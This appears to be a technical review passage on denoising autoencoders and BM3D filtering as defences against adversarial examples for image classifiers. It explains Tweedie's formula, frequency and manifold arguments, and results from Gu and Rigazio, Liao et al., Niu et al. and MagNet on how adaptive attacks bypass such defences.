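E[ ‖x − a‖² | x̃ ] = E[ ‖x − μ‖² | x̃ ] + ‖a − μ‖², where μ = E[x | x̃]

The first term doesn't depend on a, and the second is zero when a = μ. So the best possible output is μ, the average of all clean pictures that could have produced x̃, weighted by their probability. If a smudged digit is equally likely to be a particular 3 or a particular 8, the ideal output is an 8 whose left side is half grey. Tekalp notes that this averaging typically removes fine texture from a restored image.

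For Gaussian noise the average has a remarkably simple form. Let p(x) be the probability density of clean pictures and φ the density of the noise. The density of noisy pictures is then

p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x) φ(x̃ − x) dx

Differentiating the Gaussian φ(x̃ − x) with respect to x̃ multiplies it by (x − x̃)/σ², which gives

∇p_σ(x̃) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − x̃) p(x) φ(x̃ − x) dx

Now divide both sides by p_σ(x̃). On the left this gives the gradient of log p_σ. On the right, p(x)φ(x̃ − x)/p_σ(x̃) is the probability density of x given x̃, so the integral becomes the average of x − x̃, which is E[x | x̃] − x̃. Rearranging gives

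E[x | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

Statisticians know this as Tweedie's formula. Robbins published it in 1956, crediting Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa did so independently in 1961, according to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024). *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) repeats a claim that Dyson had the formula in 1926. The gradient ∇ log p_σ, called the score, points in the direction in which the probability density of noisy pictures rises fastest. The ideal denoiser takes a single step in that direction by adding σ² times the score to the noisy picture.

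The formula uses the density of noisy pictures, which is the density of clean pictures after a Gaussian blur. The blur matters because clean pictures lie on a manifold, a thin surface. Away from that surface, the clean density is zero and has no slope to follow, while the blurred density rises towards the surface from everywhere. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli point out that the formula also holds at any noise level.

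Vincent connected denoising autoencoders with the score in 2011. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) proved that as σ shrinks to zero, the correction made by an ideal denoising autoencoder approaches σ² times the score of the clean density. They found this surprising because training never computes a density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that diffusion models, the image generators that developed from this work, depend on the same formula.

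### One dimension, with numbers

Suppose the clean signal is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1. The noisy number then has variance 5, so log p_σ(x̃) is −x̃²/10 plus a constant, and the score is −x̃/5. For an observation of 3 the score is −0.6, and the ideal output is

3 + 1 × (−0.6) = 2.4

Walters's *Empirical Bayes Methods* gives a shrinkage rule for Gaussian signals in Gaussian noise that produces the same answer. When the mean is zero, the rule multiplies the observation by the signal variance divided by the total variance, which is 4/5 here. BM3D's Wiener step has the same form, but uses the squared value of one coefficient in place of the signal variance.

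If the observation rises from 3 to 3.1, the output rises from 2.4 to 2.48, which is 0.8 times the change in the observation. If the signal variance is instead 0.01 and the noise is unchanged, the factor becomes 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. An observation of 3 then gives an output of about 0.03, and raising it by 0.1 adds only about 0.001. Because clean signals are almost always close to zero in this case, the denoiser removes nearly all of a large observation as noise.

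An image can vary in many directions. If clean data have variance 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, adding 0.1 to the input in each direction changes the output by 0.08 in the first and 0.001 in the second. The denoiser passes most of a change along the data manifold and suppresses nearly all of a change across it.

Alain and Bengio explain this as a balance between two pressures. For small noise, they show that the training loss is approximately

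E[ ‖g(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂g/∂x‖² ]

The first term is small when g reproduces clean inputs accurately, and the second grows with g's sensitivity to changes in its input in any direction. Sensitivity along the manifold reduces the first term by more than it increases the second, because g must produce different outputs for neighbouring pictures there. Clean pictures don't vary across the manifold, so sensitivity in that direction only increases the second term. If g multiplies its input by a in the one-dimensional example, the expression is 4(1 − a)² + a², which is smallest at a = 0.8.

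Principal component analysis makes a cruder version of this choice. It keeps some directions almost whole, deletes the others, and uses the same directions for every input. An autoencoder with a non-linear encoder can use different directions for different pictures, and so follow a curved manifold. Trained networks seem to behave this way. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli cite an analysis which found that denoisers without offset terms approximately project each picture onto a subspace of few dimensions. This subspace has fewer dimensions when the noise is stronger.

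The Gaussian example makes denoising look gentler than it is, because its factor is always below 1. Differentiating Tweedie's formula gives the general factor in one dimension:

g′(x̃) = 1 + σ² (log p_σ)″(x̃)

An ideal denoiser multiplies a small change in its input x̃ by the variance of the clean signal given x̃, divided by the noise variance. Suppose the clean signal is either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 1. The ideal output is then 3 · tanh(3x̃). Near x̃ = 3 this function is almost flat, so small changes in the input have almost no effect on the output. At x̃ = 0 the two clean values are equally likely, the variance is 9, and the denoiser multiplies small changes by 9. Moving the input from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 0.87. Random noise rarely produces an input near 0, because the noise would have to be about three standard deviations from its mean.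 But an ideal denoiser is insensitive to small changes only near the places where clean data gather, and it can be very sensitive halfway between them.

### How this differs from BM3D

Both methods need a prior, which is an assumption about what clean images look like. Tekalp classes the idea that image patches repeat as a hand-crafted prior, the kind researchers wrote down before deep learning. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli consider hand-crafted priors too simple to generate the complex features of real scenes. A denoising autoencoder's prior comes from its training images, the design of its network and the way it was trained.

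| | BM3D | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prior comes from | people's rules about repetition and sparsity | training pictures and the chosen corruption |
| Evidence for repairing a block | similar blocks in the same picture | patterns common in the training set |
| Noise level | a setting, chosen for each picture | the level or levels used in training |
| Effect of a tiny input change | usually small, with jumps where a selection changes | continuous, though steep in places |

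Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli report that denoising networks without offset terms, trained on barely noticeable noise, also give high-quality results on much stronger noise.

Unfamiliar pictures are a more serious difficulty. A learned denoiser shifts its output towards what was typical in its training data. BM3D has no training data, so it doesn't do this, although it does badly on pictures without repetition. In the one-dimensional example with signal variance 4, the learned denoiser's output averages 0.8 times the true value x, and its expected squared error is 0.04x² + 0.64. Averaged over typical signals, this error is 0.8, which is lower than the error of 1 from leaving the noise in. But when x is above 3 or below −3, denoising gives a larger expected error than leaving the noise in, and at x = 10 that error is 4.64. If the unfamiliar detail lies in a direction where the training data hardly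 varied, the denoiser removes almost all of it.

A denoiser can also add detail that isn't in its input. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli started from random noise and repeatedly took small steps in the direction of a trained denoiser's correction, adding some fresh noise at each step. This produced images with sharp contours, junctions and shading. They describe the process as amplifying and "hallucinating" structure in the noise. A single pass over a slightly noisy photograph changes far less, but it uses the same learned prior.

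### Training on adversarial examples

A defender can train the autoencoder to remove adversarial perturbations by computing an attack on the classifier in step 2 instead of drawing random noise. The other steps stay the same. Gu and Rigazio did this on MNIST with an autoencoder whose layers had 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units. They also trained it to leave clean digits unchanged.

Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018), in *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, trained a denoising autoencoder on 60,000 clean digits and 60,000 digits attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.25. They computed the attacks from the gradient of a small classifier. After 150 passes through the data, the mean squared error had fallen to 0.0049 per pixel, a typical error of 7% of the brightness range. By comparison, changing every pixel by 0.25 gives a mean squared error of 0.0625.

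The ideal output is still the average clean picture given the input, but Tweedie's formula no longer describes it, because the perturbation isn't Gaussian and depends on both the picture and the classifier. With a mixed training set, the average becomes

w · x̃ + (1 − w) · E[x | x̃, attacked]

where w is the probability that the input is clean, judging by its appearance. The network therefore has to recognise attacked inputs as well as repair them. FGSM makes this easy, since its uniform steps leave a conspicuous pattern on the black background of a digit. Nothing in the training teaches the network to deal with an attack that leaves a different pattern.

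Training with Gaussian noise doesn't tie the denoiser to any particular attack or classifier. Gu and Rigazio also trained networks this way for comparison, using σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

Either way, the denoiser is never trained on attacks computed against it. To cover attacks on the combined system f(g(x)), a defender would have to recompute them against the current denoiser throughout training, much as Mądry and colleagues did for a classifier alone. Sahay and colleagues assumed instead that the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser.

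## Why would a filter for random noise remove an adversarial perturbation?

Removing an adversarial perturbation from a picture looks like a job for a denoiser. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, call this a natural idea. The case for it rests on five claims:

1. Adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise.
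2. They lie mostly in the high frequencies, the fine detail that filters smooth away.
3. They push images off the data manifold, and a denoiser brings them back.
4. A denoiser works in front of any classifier, without retraining it.
5. A filter with hard thresholds gives the attacker no useful gradient.

The claim about gradients depends on how well workarounds such as BPDA perform. The other claims are about images, noise and classifiers, and researchers have tested them directly.

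### Small, but not random

An FGSM perturbation with a budget of 8/255 changes every value by 8 grey levels, so it has the same root-mean-square size as Gaussian noise with σ = 8, a low noise level for BM3D. The perturbation often looks like static when magnified.

Classifiers react very differently to random noise and adversarial perturbations. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. Gaussian noise with a budget of 4/255 had a negligible effect on the stability of its features, while attacks with the same budget cut its accuracy to zero. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, added Gaussian noise to clean photographs and saw no obvious effect on a classifier's accuracy.

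Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum explains the gap. The sum shifts by ε·m·n when every change has the same sign as its weight, but typically by only about ε·m·√n when the signs are random, because most of the contributions cancel. With n = 150,000, the chosen perturbation has nearly 400 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

The main flaw in the analogy with noise is that the errors in an adversarial perturbation need not be independent. BM3D assumes that the error at each pixel is independent of the picture and of the errors elsewhere. An attacker computes the perturbation from the picture and the model, and can coordinate the changes across all the pixels. Averaging and thresholding remove noise because independent errors rarely form a pattern across pixels, but a perturbation budget doesn't stop an attacker from creating one.

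### Patterns that survive a threshold

The four-block example from BM3D's first pass shows the effect coordination can have. Suppose the true value is 100 in all four blocks, there is no random noise, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. The filter's threshold is 8.1 when σ is 3 and 13.5 when σ is 5.

| Change to the four values | Coefficients after the change | Output at threshold 8.1 | Output at threshold 13.5 |
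|---|---|---|---|
| +8, +8, +8, +8 | 216, 0, 0, 0 | 108, 108, 108, 108 | 108, 108, 108, 108 |
| +8, +8, −8, −8 | 200, 16, 0, 0 | 108, 108, 92, 92 | 108, 108, 92, 92 |
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 200, 0, 11.3, 11.3 | 108, 92, 108, 92 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |

All three perturbations have the same size in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. The higher threshold removes the alternating one. The shared shift survives both thresholds, and would survive any threshold low enough to keep the picture, because it changes only the coefficient that also holds the picture's brightness. The filter cannot distinguish this input from a clean photograph of something slightly brighter.

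Random noise rarely has the same sign at one position in every block of a group. With 16 blocks and independent errors, the chance is 1 in 32,768.

The coefficient of a coordinated pattern grows with the square root of the number of values in the group, so BM3D can preserve a faint repeated perturbation as well as it recovers faint repeated detail. A full group has 1,024 values. Raising the first eight blocks by 8 grey levels and lowering the last eight by 8 produces a single coefficient of 8 × √1,024 = 256, whereas random noise of the same size typically produces coefficients of about 8. Deleting the larger coefficient would require setting σ to about 95. Block matching wouldn't necessarily break up the pattern either, since blocks 16 grey levels apart have a distance of 256, well under the first pass's limit of 2,500.

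The perturbation budget allows patterns like these, but the examples don't show that an attacker who doesn't know about the filter would produce them by accident.

### What happens when most of the perturbation is gone

Niu and colleagues tested the idea of denoising without using a denoiser. They had the clean images, which a defence in real use would not, so they could isolate the perturbation, delete part of it and add the rest back. This gave the defence an unrealistic advantage, because the deletion did not damage the image itself. They attacked ResNet-152, a standard convolutional network, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

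They first deleted a random 30% to 80% of an FGSM perturbation. At budgets of 4 and 8, deleting half of it barely improved accuracy. At a budget of 8, deleting 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Even at a budget of 1, accuracy after the deletion was still nearly 30 points below the clean figure. Deleting the perturbation in patches didn't help either.

The arithmetic of weighted sums predicts roughly this result. Deleting 80% of the values at random leaves a fifth of the shift, as if the attacker had used the whole perturbation with a budget of 1.6. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Niu and colleagues found that undefended accuracy under FGSM had already fallen to 16.4% at a budget of 1 and 11.0% at a budget of 2. The remaining fifth is still about 77 times as effective as random noise at the full budget.

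Unlike random deletion, a denoiser removes some kinds of pattern and keeps others, so it might remove the harmful part first or leave it behind. Niu and colleagues' next test shows how much it matters which part is removed. They used a wavelet transform to split the perturbation into four equal bands, one coarse (LL) and three of fine detail (LH, HL and HH), and deleted selected bands. The table gives the accuracy under PGD.

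| Bands deleted from the perturbation | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (LL) | 18% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Horizontal detail (LH) | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Vertical detail (HL) | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diagonal detail (HH) | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| LL, LH and HL together | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Deleting the LL, LH and HL bands from the perturbation removes 75% of its coefficients and restores most of the accuracy, and Niu and colleagues report similar results for FGSM. Deleting 80% of the coefficients at random restored almost none of it. So a denoiser could in principle succeed without removing the whole perturbation. But a real filter has to delete the same bands from the picture too, which leaves little more than a faint diagonal texture.

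JPEG compression is a more realistic comparison. It takes the discrete cosine transform of each 8×8 block and rounds the coefficients, which sets many small ones to zero. This is much like BM3D's thresholding, but without the grouping. In Niu and colleagues' test on 1,000 images, JPEG compression lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.9% to 75.1%. MI-FGSM in the table is FGSM iterated with momentum.

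| Attack | Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 16.4% | 11.0% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| FGSM | JPEG | 59.9% | 46.4% | 30.9% | 22.3% |
| MI-FGSM | none | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MI-FGSM | JPEG | 57.8% | 44.8% | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| PGD | none | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | JPEG | 63.7% | 56.0% | 45.5% | 27.1% |

Ordinary perturbations can therefore be partly removed. JPEG compression recovered much of the lost accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1, but much less at 8. Niu and colleagues describe adaptive attacks only on their own defence and on an adversarially trained network, so the JPEG figures appear to measure accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the compression.

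They also computed the difference between an autoencoder's codes for the attacked and clean images and set random parts of it to zero. Removing a quarter of the difference did almost nothing against PGD, and removing three quarters raised accuracy to only about 48%. Their proposed defence, which compresses fine and coarse features separately, reached 53.7% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation budget of 8, but clean accuracy fell to 70%. Leaving the coarse features uncompressed lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 19.1 points, depending on the budget.

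### Error amplification

The perturbation left after denoising can be too faint to see and still change the label, because the classifier amplifies it from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect. They trained two denoisers on attacked ImageNet photographs, both with the usual aim of reducing pixel error. One was a convolutional denoising autoencoder. The other, DUNET, added shortcuts that carry fine detail around the autoencoder's bottleneck, and it estimated the perturbation and subtracted it from the image. The attacks were generated without taking the denoisers into account.

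| | Clean accuracy | Pixel error, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Pixel error, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 58.3% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| DUNET | 75.3% | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At a budget of 16, DUNET removed more than 60% of the pixel error and accuracy went slightly down. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error and did far better. On clean images it introduced just as much error, 0.0360, and the classifier still got 58.3% right. So the amount of error matters less than its direction. What DUNET left behind was small but still pointed where the attacker had aimed it. (DUNET did help against attacks computed on a different classifier, where it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7% at the same budget.)

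A short calculation shows how a residue can grow. Let e₀ be the part of the perturbation that gets through the denoiser, and let eₗ be the change it causes in the output of layer l. For small changes,

eₗ ≈ Jₗ · eₗ₋₁

where Jₗ is the table of slopes of that layer. After L layers the change is J_L ⋯ J₂J₁e₀. If each of ten layers stretches it by a factor of 1.3, it grows almost 14-fold. A denoiser that removed 80% of the perturbation would then still leave a final change 2.8 times the size of the original perturbation.

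Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ZeroPur*, derive a version of this formula with a second-order term and present it as an explanation of how layers amplify a perturbation. Under the formula, a perturbation can shrink or grow, depending on the slopes. Growth is likely because the attacker picks the directions that the network stretches most, while random error is spread over all directions. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, also notes that the budget limits changes to pixels but not to the network's internal features.

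Liao and colleagues responded by training the denoiser to minimise the difference between the classifier's internal responses to the clean and denoised images, instead of the difference between their pixels. This targets the error that affects classification, but gives up some of the independence from the classifier that made denoising attractive. It also isn't always enough. In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained subtracting denoisers with both kinds of loss for a ResNet-50 network. Under PGD with a budget of 0.003, less than one grey level, accuracy was 1.8% without a denoiser, 2.0% with the pixel loss and 8.3% with the feature loss.

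### Are perturbations high-frequency?

Frequency here means how quickly brightness varies across a picture. A clear sky is low-frequency and the weave of a cloth is high-frequency. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly. A filter that cuts high frequencies therefore removes a larger share of the noise than of the picture, and it would also remove a larger share of an adversarial perturbation if the perturbation were high-frequency.

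Several measurements suggest that adversarial perturbations are often high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found this tendency in perturbations against ordinarily trained networks. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared clean and attacked images across several models and attacks, and found that the damage tends to increase with frequency. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CLIP, a low-frequency attack needed a perturbation budget of 16/255 to do as much harm as a high-frequency attack with 2/255.

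Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured PGD and FGSM perturbations against convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For both attacks, power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the high ones. Part of this rise occurs because they summed the power over all directions at each frequency. Doubling the frequency roughly doubles the number of components in the sum, so even noise with equal power in every component would show an upward slope.

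Other results contradict the general rule. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call the rule a common misconception and conclude that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, with marked differences between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations do harm at both low and high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but mainly at low frequencies on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used PGD confined to one range of frequencies to attack models that answer questions about pictures. At 8/255, the low-frequency attack succeeded 79% of the time and the high-frequency attack 82%.

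The classifier's design matters too. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Attacks harmed the convolutional networks at middle and high frequencies, and the transformers at low and middle frequencies. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the CLIP models Nie and colleagues tested are also vision transformers.

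The most plausible reading is that perturbations go wherever the classifier is sensitive. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies, and that perturbations against it then shift to low ones. A low-pass filter in front of a classifier also reduces the system's sensitivity to high frequencies, so an attacker who takes the filter into account would have reason to make the same shift. Low-frequency attacks are feasible, and *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes one that searches through the internal codes of an image generator and produces perturbations concentrated near zero frequency.

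Relying on low frequencies does not make a network safe either. Shao and colleagues trained networks on images with scrambled high-frequency structure. This greatly changed which frequencies the networks relied on, but made them only modestly more robust.

BM3D relies on the perturbation being weak in every coefficient, which is a slightly different assumption from the one behind a blur. It deletes weak coefficients at any frequency and keeps strong ones, so it can preserve a sharp repeated edge and remove a faint, slow ripple. A high-frequency pattern that repeats from block to block violates this assumption.

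### Off the data manifold

Liu and colleagues assume that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images, and that purification means returning them to it. In their experiments, blurring an adversarial image moved its features part of the way back towards those of the original. Pei and colleagues cite earlier work that found adversarial examples mainly in regions of low probability under the training distribution.

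Liu and colleagues approximate the manifold of natural images with the classifier's own features. But a misclassified picture is bound to have unusual features for its true class, whether or not its pixels form an unnatural image. Their plots show that blurring partly undoes the attack's effect on the classifier, but they can't show that the picture had left the manifold.

There is still reason to expect many perturbations to point off the manifold, because training constrains a classifier's answers only on pictures like those it has seen. Its output can therefore change steeply in directions in which natural pictures never vary. A denoising autoencoder suppresses changes in these directions. However, the classifier's output may also change steeply along the manifold, where the autoencoder lets most of a perturbation through.

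Nie and colleagues tried an attack of roughly this kind, which adjusts the colour curves of a whole photograph. Equal values in a colour channel shift by the same amount, so repeated blocks change in nearly the same way, as in the example of +8 in all four blocks. The attack cut CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%, and their defence, which uses a low-pass copy of the picture as its guide, raised it only to 3.7%. Against a small adversarial patch in one corner, which low-pass filtering largely suppresses, accuracy with the same defence was 57.3%. The colour results show that an attack can work without adding anything that resembles noise, but the attack isn't constrained by an ordinary ℓ∞ budget, so they are weak evidence about performance at 8/255.

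### Filter strength and lost detail

A stronger filter can remove more of the perturbation, but it also removes more of the picture. In the four-block example, raising the threshold from 8.1 to 13.5 removes the alternating perturbation. However, the filter then erases genuine differences of up to about 19 grey levels between two paired blocks, compared with about 11 at the lower threshold.

Classifiers use some of the fine detail in an image. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on pictures with the low frequencies removed, and the networks reached 50% accuracy using features that people can barely see. A filter strong enough to remove all the fine detail would therefore also remove evidence about the label.

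Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying the cut-off of a low-pass filter in front of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. When the filter let through very little detail, accuracy was low and nearly the same for clean and attacked pictures. As it let through more detail, accuracy on clean pictures rose to its normal level. Accuracy on attacked pictures peaked at around 40%, then fell to zero as more of the perturbation passed through with the detail.

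Learned filters also involve a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Huang and colleagues trained a network that produces a separate small filter for each pixel. They tested it with a ResNet-50 classifier that scored 91.3% on clean images without a filter. With one version of the filter, the classifier scored 92.8% on clean images but 0.4% under PGD with a budget of 0.01. With another version, it scored 52.5% under the same attack, but clean accuracy fell to 79.1%. They note that the robustness of such filters depends on the size of the perturbations in their training data.

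Past a certain point, stronger filtering lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. DiffPure, a 2022 method, adds Gaussian noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. Pei and colleagues report that on ImageNet at 4/255, raising the noise setting from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy from 40.6% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell by another 11 points, to 61.7%, and robust accuracy dropped back to 41.7%, because the classifier could no longer recognise enough of the pictures to benefit from the extra filtering.

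### Does it fit any classifier?

The practical argument for denoisers is the strongest, because the alternative, retraining the classifier for robustness, takes a lot of computation and has side effects. Nie and colleagues found that two versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples averaged 43.6% and 50.1% accuracy on clean images across 16 datasets, compared with 63.6% for the original. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training also protects less well against attacks not used in training.

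A denoiser can be used with any classifier, but it doesn't work equally well with all of them, because a classifier trained on sharp pictures now has to classify smoothed ones. In Nie and colleagues' tests of a plain low-pass filter, the results depended heavily on the task. On general objects, the filter lowered CLIP's clean accuracy only from 79.4% to 78.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from zero to 30.8%. On fine-grained tasks, such as telling apart breeds of pet or models of car, clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.2%, and accuracy under attack reached only 8.2%.

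Retraining the classifier on filtered pictures would reduce this mismatch, but it would lose the convenience and introduce new weaknesses. Yin and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained behind a low-pass filter was more robust to random noise and blur but less robust to fog and changes in contrast.

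## Did denoising autoencoders protect classifiers?

Denoising autoencoders protected classifiers well against attackers who ignored the autoencoder, but very little against attackers who took it into account. Gu and Rigazio, whom Liao and colleagues credit with first proposing the defence, reported both findings in a 2014 paper. Later teams tried to fix the weakness by hiding the autoencoder's weights, picking one of several autoencoders at random, or changing the training loss.

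### The first defence and the first attack on it

Gu and Rigazio attacked four MNIST classifiers. Two were small networks with two hidden layers, one was built on an autoencoder, and one was convolutional. The attack minimised c‖δ‖₂ + L(f(x + δ), l), where l is the label the attacker wants. For each classifier, they trained an autoencoder on the attacks against it and tested that autoencoder on the attacks against all four. The table gives the error rates on attacked digits, and the last column is for an autoencoder trained only with Gaussian noise.

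| Classifier | No denoiser | Autoencoder trained on attacks on this classifier | Autoencoders trained on attacks on the others | Autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 2.3% | 2.3–5.2% | 5.0% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.2–5.4% | 4.9% |
| Built on an autoencoder | 99.6% | 2.7% | 3.5–9.2% | 11.5% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 7.6–8.3% | 9.1% |

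Every autoencoder trained on attacks corrected at least 90% of the errors, whichever classifier the attack came from, and raised the error rate on clean digits by at most about 0.3 points. The autoencoder trained without adversarial examples did nearly as well. Using a Gaussian blur five pixels wide instead left error rates of 44% to 68%.

Gu and Rigazio then ran the same attack on each autoencoder and its classifier combined as a single network. It succeeded with smaller perturbations than it had needed against the classifier alone. The next table gives the average distortion, a measure based on the squared change per pixel. Its last column is for the Deep Contractive Network, which they proposed as a replacement.

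| Classifier | Alone | Behind an autoencoder | Deep Contractive Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Built on an autoencoder | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The attack is possible because the autoencoder and the classifier together form one differentiable network. The chain rule gives its gradient:

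∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

J_g is the denoiser's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output pixel with respect to each input pixel. The second factor is the gradient an attacker would compute for the classifier alone, and J_g converts it into a gradient for the original pixels. The software that trains an autoencoder already computes products of this kind, so an attacker needs no new method.

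By the chain rule, a small perturbation δ reaches the classifier as approximately J_g δ, where J_g is the denoiser's Jacobian. This alone doesn't explain why a smaller perturbation was enough. If the denoiser halved every change, the attacker would need a perturbation twice as large. A smaller one is enough only if the denoiser stretches the perturbation in some harmful direction or moves the clean digit closer to the boundary between two labels. The training doesn't rule out either effect. Gu and Rigazio similarly suggest that an autoencoder trained without the classification objective has more "blind spots" with respect to it.

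### Training the classifier to be less sensitive

Gu and Rigazio concluded that preprocessing could not solve the problem, because an attacker can always send the gradient back through it. Their Deep Contractive Network has no denoiser. It is a classifier with a training penalty on its sensitivity to the input, an idea they took from an earlier kind of autoencoder. Ideally, training would minimise

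L(f(x), y) + λ‖∂f/∂x‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing this penalty for a whole network was too expensive, so they penalised each layer separately:

L(f(x), y) + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here hⱼ is the output of layer j, and h₀ is the input. The penalty limits the sensitivity of the whole network because the network's slopes are the product of the layers' slopes, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. But the penalty is stricter than necessary because it discourages a layer from being steep even in directions that later layers ignore. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that it limits what the network can learn.

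The average distortion needed for a successful attack rose by 8% to 27%, and the error rate on clean digits rose by up to half a percentage point. The attack still succeeded on every digit. A simpler method, adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training, achieved most of the same gain. On the network with 200 units per layer, it raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the contractive penalty. The similar results are unsurprising, because training on slightly noisy inputs is approximately the same as penalising sensitivity.

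### MagNet: detect, then repair

The MagNet defence of Meng and Chen adds detectors that reject suspicious pictures before the autoencoder tries to repair them. It uses two kinds:

- One measures the reconstruction error ‖x − g(x)‖. An autoencoder trained on normal pictures reproduces them well and reproduces unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an attack.
- The other compares the classifier's probabilities for x and for g(x). The two should agree on a normal picture. The detector first divides the logits by 10 or 40, because a very confident classifier otherwise gives almost all the probability to one label both times, which conceals the difference.

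Meng and Chen set the thresholds on normal pictures, allowing each detector to reject at most 0.1% of MNIST digits and 0.5% or 1% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Pictures that pass every detector go to an autoencoder called the reformer, which repairs them before they reach the classifier. Meng and Chen trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoders to remove Gaussian noise and the MNIST ones to copy clean digits.

MagNet worked well against attackers who knew nothing about it. The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack cut the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 0%. With MagNet, accuracy under this attack was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. The lowest accuracy in ten tests on each dataset was 92.0% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

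However, Meng and Chen counted an attacked picture as a success if MagNet either classified it correctly or rejected it, so these scores are not robust accuracy in the usual sense. This is how MagNet could score 99.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs attacked with FGSM at a budget of about 6/255, well above its 86.8% on clean ones. Counting rejections as successes makes sense where a person can look at the rejected pictures, but less sense where the system has to act on every picture.

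The reformer can usually repair the small perturbations that the detectors miss, and the detectors easily catch the large ones that the reformer can't repair. Meng and Chen varied the margin κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack and found that MagNet's performance dipped at intermediate values, where neither part worked at its best. Even there, its score on CIFAR-10 stayed above 80%.

### Can random choice keep a defence secret?

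Meng and Chen reported that an attacker with full knowledge could defeat the reformer every time. Rather than try to prevent this, they borrowed an idea from cryptography, where the cipher can be public as long as the key is secret. A defender could train many autoencoders and choose one at random for each picture, so the attacker wouldn't know which one to attack.

They trained eight for CIFAR-10, using a loss that rewarded them for differing from one another:

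Σᵢ MSE(x, gᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(gᵢ(x), ḡ(x))

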